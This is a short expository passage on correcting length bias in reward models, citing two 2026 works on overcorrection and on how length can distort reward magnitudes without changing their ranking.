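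After identifying a feature that biases a reward model, researchers must still decide how much of its influence to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that length bias is more than a spurious correlation, because length also reflects how much information an answer contains, and that existing corrections often overcorrect. Accuracy on fixed comparisons may not reveal the remaining error, because length can distort the size of rewards without changing their order, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains.
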